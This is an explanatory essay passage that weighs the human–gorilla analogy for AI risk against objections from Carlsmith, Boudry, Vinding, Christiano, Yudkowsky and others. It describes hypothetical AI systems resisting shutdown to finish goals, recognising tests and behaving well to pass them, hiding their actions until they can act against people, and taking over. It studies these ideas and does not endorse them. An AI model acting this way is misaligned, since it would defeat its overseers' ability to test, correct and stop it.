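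AI may also be speeding up its own improvement. In November 2026, METR found that AI might be making Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders can't easily assess METR's evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

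A doubling of speed falls short of an intelligence explosion, and the gain could fade if the remaining work depends on judgement that the models lack. But the gaps in the models' abilities might also close unevenly. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, a steady trend in software tasks would give little warning about the abilities that matter most for control.

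## How does our position facing AI differ from the gorillas' position facing us?

Even an AI with a decisive advantage might not treat humans as humans have treated gorillas. Humans build AI and can study it, test it and refuse to release it, while gorillas never had any such power over humans. But AI has some advantages over humans that humans never had over gorillas.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains a method for judging such comparisons that the philosopher Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The method uses a table with one column for the familiar case and one for the case someone wants to learn about. Each row lists a known similarity, a known difference, or an open point, which is something true of the familiar case that may or may not be true of the other. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already named these the positive,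 negative and neutral analogy. Someone arguing from analogy picks an open point and infers that the two cases match there too.

Hesse required the likenesses to be causally connected to the feature someone wants to infer, however many likenesses there are. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. But these likenesses may have little to do with what makes life possible. Hesse also required that no known difference remove an essential part of the cause.

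For humans, gorillas and AI, the table looks like this:

| | Humans facing gorillas | AI facing humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Likeness** | Humans are far better at some mental tasks | AI is far better at some mental tasks |
| **Likeness** | Humans have weaknesses, such as strength | AI has weaknesses, such as judgement |
| **Difference** | Gorillas had no say in how humans evolved | People choose how to train AI |
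| **Difference** | Humans evolved by natural selection | Companies design and select AI |
| **Difference** | Gorillas have no science of the human mind | People can study AI |
| **Difference** | Humans never needed gorillas | AI needs human industry |
| **Difference** | Humans take about 20 years to grow up | AI systems can copy everything they have learned |
| **Difference** | Humans pulled ahead over millions of years | AI improves within months |
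| **Open point** | Human aims conflict with gorillas' needs | Will AI's aims conflict with human needs? |
| **Open point** | Humans have a decisive advantage | Will AI gain one? |

The similarity in mental ability is relevant because mental abilities helped humans become dominant, largely by making human culture possible. A difference between the two cases weakens the argument only if it removes something that helped put gorillas under human control. AI's lack of hair, for example, doesn't weaken it, because human hair isn't why humans control gorillas.

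Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembles laboratory electricity and asked whether pointed metal would attract both. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made," rather than treating the list as proof. Nobody can safely test an AI takeover this way, so it is more important to get the causes right.

### People choose how to train AI

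Carlsmith writes that people will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. He considers this difference a more important objection to the analogy than the fact that chimpanzees never controlled mice. He makes the same point about comparisons with an alien invasion, since "we get to build the aliens" (Carlsmith, 2024). Developers choose what a system learns from, which behaviour to reward and whether to release the result.

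However, controlling an AI's training may not be enough to control its aims. Carlsmith says so in a footnote, adding that comparisons between evolution and machine learning are "somewhat sobering". The usual example is contraception. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants by giving them desires for things like sex and food, but many people now satisfy these desires while choosing to have no children. Although evolution, unlike a developer, has no intentions, the example shows that a process can select for one result and produce minds that want something else. Developers also reward behaviour, and more than one aim can lead to the same behaviour during training.

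A system trained in this way might be very good at pursuing the wrong aim. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile following the wrong target, not a nuclear plant melting down. An AI that loses money on the stock market because it forecasts badly is incompetent but not misaligned.

Developers can also test a system before releasing it, whereas gorillas had no way to test humans. How much this helps depends on whether the system can tell that it is being tested. Suppose developers train 1,000 systems and 100 of them have bad aims. If tests catch 90 of the 100 and pass all the good ones, 10 of the 910 systems that pass are bad, or about 1 percent. But if the bad systems usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only 10, then 90 of the 990 that pass are bad, or about 9 percent, only slightly less than the 10 percent without testing.

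The people who make these choices are also a small group with strong commercial reasons to release their products. Carlsmith argues that misaligned systems may still be "superficially attractive to deploy". In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. He evidently doesn't think the ability to steer AI removes the danger, though he thinks a good outcome is more likely.

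### Would AI want power?

Humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection, which favours animals that survive and compete successfully. In a forum post called *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry asks why an AI would want to dominate anyone when it did not come from this process. He writes that equally intelligent minds can have completely different aims, and that some might do nothing.

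The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. People might not link the two if they had evolved from orangutans, which mostly live alone, or from elephants, whose females cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun think seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), likewise accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

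This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine must be ambitious. But gorillas came to harm mostly because people wanted resources such as timber, ore and meat, not because anyone wanted to rule them. The orangutan and elephant examples also show how animals treat their own kind, not how one species affects another. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", but this assumes that people can set a machine's goals reliably, which Russell's King Midas problem gives us reason to doubt.

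Russell also says a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because otherwise the coffee won't arrive. Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same things as means to those goals. Carlsmith's list of these shared means, which comes from Bostrom, includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater mental ability, better technology and more resources.

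Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The agents learned to move blocks and ramps around and lock them in place. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get over the hiders' walls. So an agent can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it. But this was a competitive game in a very simple world, and the trainers weren't trying to discourage such behaviour.

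The strength of this motive depends on the size of the goal. Suppose a machine values finishing its task at *V*, and there is a chance *p* that people will switch it off first. If preventing this would cost it *c*, including the risk that people notice and react, then resisting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

For a coffee robot with a *V* of 1 and a *p* of 1 percent, resisting is worth 0.01, so even a small downside would outweigh it. For a machine with a decades-long plan that it values at a million, the same 1 percent chance makes resisting worth 10,000. It therefore matters whether AI systems will have the large-scale goals that Ngo's argument requires.

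An AI can also be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. It could do a lot of harm, but it isn't trying to get more computers or to stop people from taking control of the grid.

### Breeding AI like dogs

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". He takes the argument from evolution more seriously, because natural selection has a long record of producing selfish creatures and can work on computers as well as on animals.

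The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour AI systems that are selfish and good at gaining power. Boudry and Friederich explain his reasoning in their paper *The Selfish Machine*. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some leave more descendants because of those differences, and descendants resemble their ancestors. Hendrycks argues that AI meets these conditions, because many AI systems exist, developers keep and copy the more successful ones, and new systems inherit features from old ones.

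Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. People have often killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, so many breeds have become less aggressive. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people control it for AI. For example, GPT-5 exists because a company decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced.

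They don't claim that this makes AI safe. An army might select the AI systems that are best at killing, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision.

A clever system might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so faking can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument. If nearly any long-term goal gives a system a reason to survive, it also gives the system a reason to deceive people who might replace it. Boudry and Friederich don't address this possibility because they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope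 of their paper.

Breeding could also weaken the breeders' control by accident. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. A diagram from their work, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows why a breeder scenario might not last. Farmers have selected animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for mental ability, which may make it harder to control.

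The size of this effect depends on how strongly the two traits are correlated. Suppose each new generation of AI is one standard deviation more able than the last, and the correlation between ability and ease of control is −0.2. If new systems fully inherit these traits, and nobody also selects for control, each generation will be 0.2 standard deviations harder to control. After ten generations, the difference would be two standard deviations, so a typical system would be harder to control than about 98 percent of the first generation. If the correlation were zero, as with the cow's milk, ease of control would not change. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI, and developers can also select for control directly.

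Boudry answered in July 2026 with a paper called *Domesticated, not feral*, according to Prior Probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. In Quillette, he agrees that evolution deserves more attention but thinks AI is further from running wild than Müller and his colleagues suggest. Müller and his colleagues say evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, a point especially relevant to the gorilla comparison. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

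### Can people understand AI better than gorillas understand people?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans came from two steps that can happen only once. Humans acquired symbolic language, which lets them build up theories about the world, and they began to improve on the technology of earlier generations. An educated person can learn how the solar system moves or how life evolved, but no chimpanzee can. Vinding thinks further progress in physics or biology will be small compared with going from no theories to today's theories.

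He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who was replying to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and can apply what they know from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals to such machines. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. People could still calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

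This difference lets people see a danger coming, discuss it and prepare for it, which gorillas can't do. But someone who understands a mind in general may still be unable to predict or stop it. A beginner at chess can know all the rules and know that the computer will win, and still lose. Naam could calculate how long a message between stars would take without knowing what it said. Researchers also have trouble seeing how particular AI systems work, because training sets a neural network's internal settings automatically instead of developers writing them by hand.

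Vinding is right that the steps from zero to one can't be repeated, but a different step might come later, and there may be further thresholds above the one humans have crossed. "Zero" is also an exaggeration for some animals, since there is evidence that their cultures accumulate a little. And an advantage can be decisive without a step from zero to one. The Aztecs had language, technology and an empire, but they lost to Cortés and his allies.

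Vinding also uses chess to argue that people are closer to the top of the scale than they may think. Players' Elo ratings predict how well they will do against each other. A human beginner might have a rating of 300, the record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have around 3,600. On these figures, Carlsen is about 2,580 points above the beginner but only about 720 below the perfect player. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and by then they had about a million times as much computing power.

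The estimate of 3,600 now looks too low. The strongest versions of the chess program Stockfish have passed it on rating lists based on games between programs. These lists aren't calibrated exactly to human ratings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no good reason to treat 3,600 as the limit. Vinding's conclusion would still hold if the limit were much higher. If perfect play were rated 4,000, Carlsen would be 1,118 points short of it, which is less than half of his lead over the beginner. A perfect player would need a rating of 5,464 to be as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above the beginner.

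But a small part of the scale can be enough to lose every match. If one player's rating is *D* points lower than another's, the weaker player can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 718 points, this is about 0.016, equivalent to one draw and 31 losses in 32 games. So even if humans are near the top in chess, they have almost no chance of beating the best machines. Chess also has fixed rules and a definite best result, whereas research and politics may leave much more room above the human level.

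Vinding says none of this justifies complacency. He mainly argues against the idea that one AI system might suddenly get far ahead of everyone else because of some improvement to its "brain".

### Who needs whom?

Humans didn't need gorillas to take over the world, but today's AI systems need people to supply their electricity, make their chips, and maintain their cooling and other equipment. If all human work stopped tomorrow, these systems would soon stop too. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could do this work.

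Being needed doesn't bring freedom, however. People depended on horses for thousands of years to pull ploughs and carry armies, but this never gave the horses control over people. Dependence can also end, as it did when tractors and cars replaced horses and mules in the United States. The country had more than 20 million of these animals in about 1915, but only around 3 million by 1960. Likewise, an AI that needed power stations might need only some people to run them, and only until it could run them itself.

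People could still use AI's dependence on them to protect themselves, because they can agree to cut off an AI's power, while horses could never agree to stop work. That becomes harder if people depend on AI for their hospitals, banks and food supply. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg similarly warn in a press release on the German science news service idw that the more people use AI to remember things, make choices and organise themselves, the harder they may find it to manage without it.

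People can also use AI to defend themselves, for example by asking AI systems to look for security weaknesses or to watch other AI systems for suspicious behaviour. Some humans protect gorillas, but gorillas can't recruit them or tell them what to do. This difference is probably one of the most important if the defending systems are loyal and nearly as capable as the attacking ones. It matters much less if the defending systems share the attackers' aims, or if one system gets far ahead of the rest before anyone notices.

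### Copying and speed

Two differences make the human position worse than the gorillas'. One is that people can copy AI systems, including everything they have learned. Carlsmith adds that AI systems are easier to edit than brains and can share information more easily. Copying would help an AI that was trying to survive, since people would have to find and stop every copy. It can also help people, because a developer who corrects a fault in one system can send the correction to every copy the company controls, which nobody can do with human soldiers.

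The other difference is speed. Carlsmith notes that nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can go through about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, roughly a million times slower than light in an optical cable. These are the speeds of components, and an AI system may need a huge number of steps for a thought that takes a brain very few. But the figures suggest that biology is nowhere near a physical limit on how fast a mind can work.

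AI also improves much faster than humans evolved. Human ancestors pulled ahead of the other apes over millions of years, but gorillas had no way to use that time. People can write laws and develop defences, but they have much less time to do it. Suppose a government takes two years to respond to a new danger. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates, they will be about 100 times as long by the time it responds. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would be about 11 times as long. Either way, a rule designed for the systems of two years earlier could easily be out of date.

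### Will AI pull ahead as suddenly as humans did?

Humans went very quickly, by evolutionary standards, from being one ape among several to controlling the planet. Some people expect a similar leap in AI, in which a system slightly better than its predecessors turns out to be enormously more powerful. Researchers call this a *fast takeoff*.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slow takeoff is more likely. By "slow" he means that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Even this would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will be easier to build and will have almost as big an impact, so the world would change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived.

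Christiano thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is the best argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI abilities, but a weak one. Evolution favoured whatever helped an individual chimpanzee leave offspring in the next generation, not aptitude for science, technology or building up culture. A small change in brains could therefore produce a sudden jump in these neglected abilities. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version of their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to pick up such gains steadily.

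Ngo examines this reasoning in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. For Christiano to be right, there must be simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and AI developers must not overlook similar changes to their own systems. Ngo gives these claims rough probabilities of 50 and 30 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. But Ngo calls his arguments speculative and says that writing them down moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

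One of his reasons is that culture may become useful abruptly even if ability improves steadily. Suppose each person who learns a skill passes it on correctly with probability *q*. On average, the number of people in the chain who have the skill is

1/(1 − *q*).

If *q* rises from 90 to 95 percent, the average chain doubles from 10 people to 20, and at 99 percent it reaches 100. A small improvement in learning could therefore greatly change what a group can do, even if something had already been selecting for culture. Ngo also points out that developers can miss important ideas, and that researchers largely gave up on neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early type.

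In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that we can learn something about minds in general from the human case, whatever evolution was selecting for. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the impact on the environment. No chimpanzee can drive a car, even with ten times a human's accident rate, or get a tenth of the way to the Moon. In his view, if evolution could turn an ape brain into a human one with fairly few genetic changes, there must be small changes to a mind that produce many new abilities at once, and AI developers might find one.

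He also argued that gradual progress might not provide any warning, because an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability to hide what it was doing improved gradually. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, because people would catch it, but once it could hide everything, it might act against them immediately.

This is a serious objection to relying on visible trends, but it doesn't show that a sudden leap is likely. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the inference from human evolution. He argues that most of what each animal learned died with it until human culture allowed learning to accumulate, and that AI can't make the same leap because developers already train it on accumulated human knowledge. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according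 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

AI progress since then fits Christiano's view better so far. It has been very fast, but METR's measurements show repeated doublings rather than one jump. Systems that fall well short of human judgement also already do valuable work. However, Yudkowsky didn't expect an early jump either. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a sufficiently general AI arrived and the world ended abruptly.

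### Mothers, dogs, partners and companies

Gorillas are only one possible comparison, and people who choose another often expect a different future. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people after it became more intelligent than them, but he admitted that he didn't know how to do this. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

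Hinton's example shows that greater intelligence doesn't have to lead to neglect or harm. But mothers evolved these instincts because babies carry their genes and need care to survive. AI has no such evolutionary history, so developers would have to create the instinct through training, and it is uncertain how well they can control the aims that training produces. The baby also has less control than Hinton suggests, since it can wake its mother but has no say in where the family lives. People cared for by AI in this way might be comfortable, but they would no longer run their own affairs.

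Our affection for AI would not be enough to keep us safe. Carlsmith (2024) describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith wants people to approach AI with more curiosity and respect, and not see it only as a tool or a competitor, but he uses Treadwell's story to warn that AI may not return these feelings.

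Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated dogs and people to their breeders. People stay in control as long as they decide which systems to copy. In 1863, Butler had made the opposite comparison, with humans as the dogs. The facts about dogs fit both versions, so they can't show which one AI will follow.

Rainey and Hochberg instead imagine a future partnership in which humans provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Biologists use the word *mutualism* for relationships that benefit both species, such as the one between bees and the flowers they pollinate. Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI could become uncontrollable if it began to evolve by natural selection. Even a successful partnership can end a partner's independence. The parts of human cells that release energy from food descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, but these parts can no longer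 survive outside the cell.

Companies are the most familiar comparison. They pursue profit and sometimes harm people as a side effect, yet governments can usually restrain them with laws, fines and courts. A company run entirely by AI might be harder to restrain, since it could lack the human limits and values that Carlsmith mentions. The English East India Company is a less reassuring example. It began as a trading business, raised its own army and came to rule much of India. The more powerful British government took over in 1858, but Indians did not regain control of their country for almost another century.

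| Comparison | AI's role | Do humans stay in control? | How do humans fare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | The human | No | Badly, often as a side effect |
| Mother and baby | The mother | Mostly not | Well, if the AI cares about them |
| Breeders and dogs | The dog | Yes, while they control copying | Well, apart from accidents and misuse |
| Mutualism | A partner | Only in part | Well, while each side needs the other |
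| Society and companies | The company | Mostly | Well on the whole, with some serious harm |

So two people can agree about how capable AI will become and still make very different forecasts. Suppose they both think that the chance of humans losing control is 90 percent if AI turns out to be like humans facing gorillas, 10 percent if it is like a dog, and 20 percent if it is like a company. One of them thinks the gorilla comparison has a 60 percent chance of being the right one and gives each of the others 20 percent. That person's overall forecast is

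0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, or 60 percent.

The other gives the gorilla analogy a weight of 20 percent and each alternative 40 percent, and so forecasts 30 percent. More facts about gorillas or dogs would not bring them closer together. For that, they would have to find out what aims training gives AI systems and whether people can keep control of the copies.
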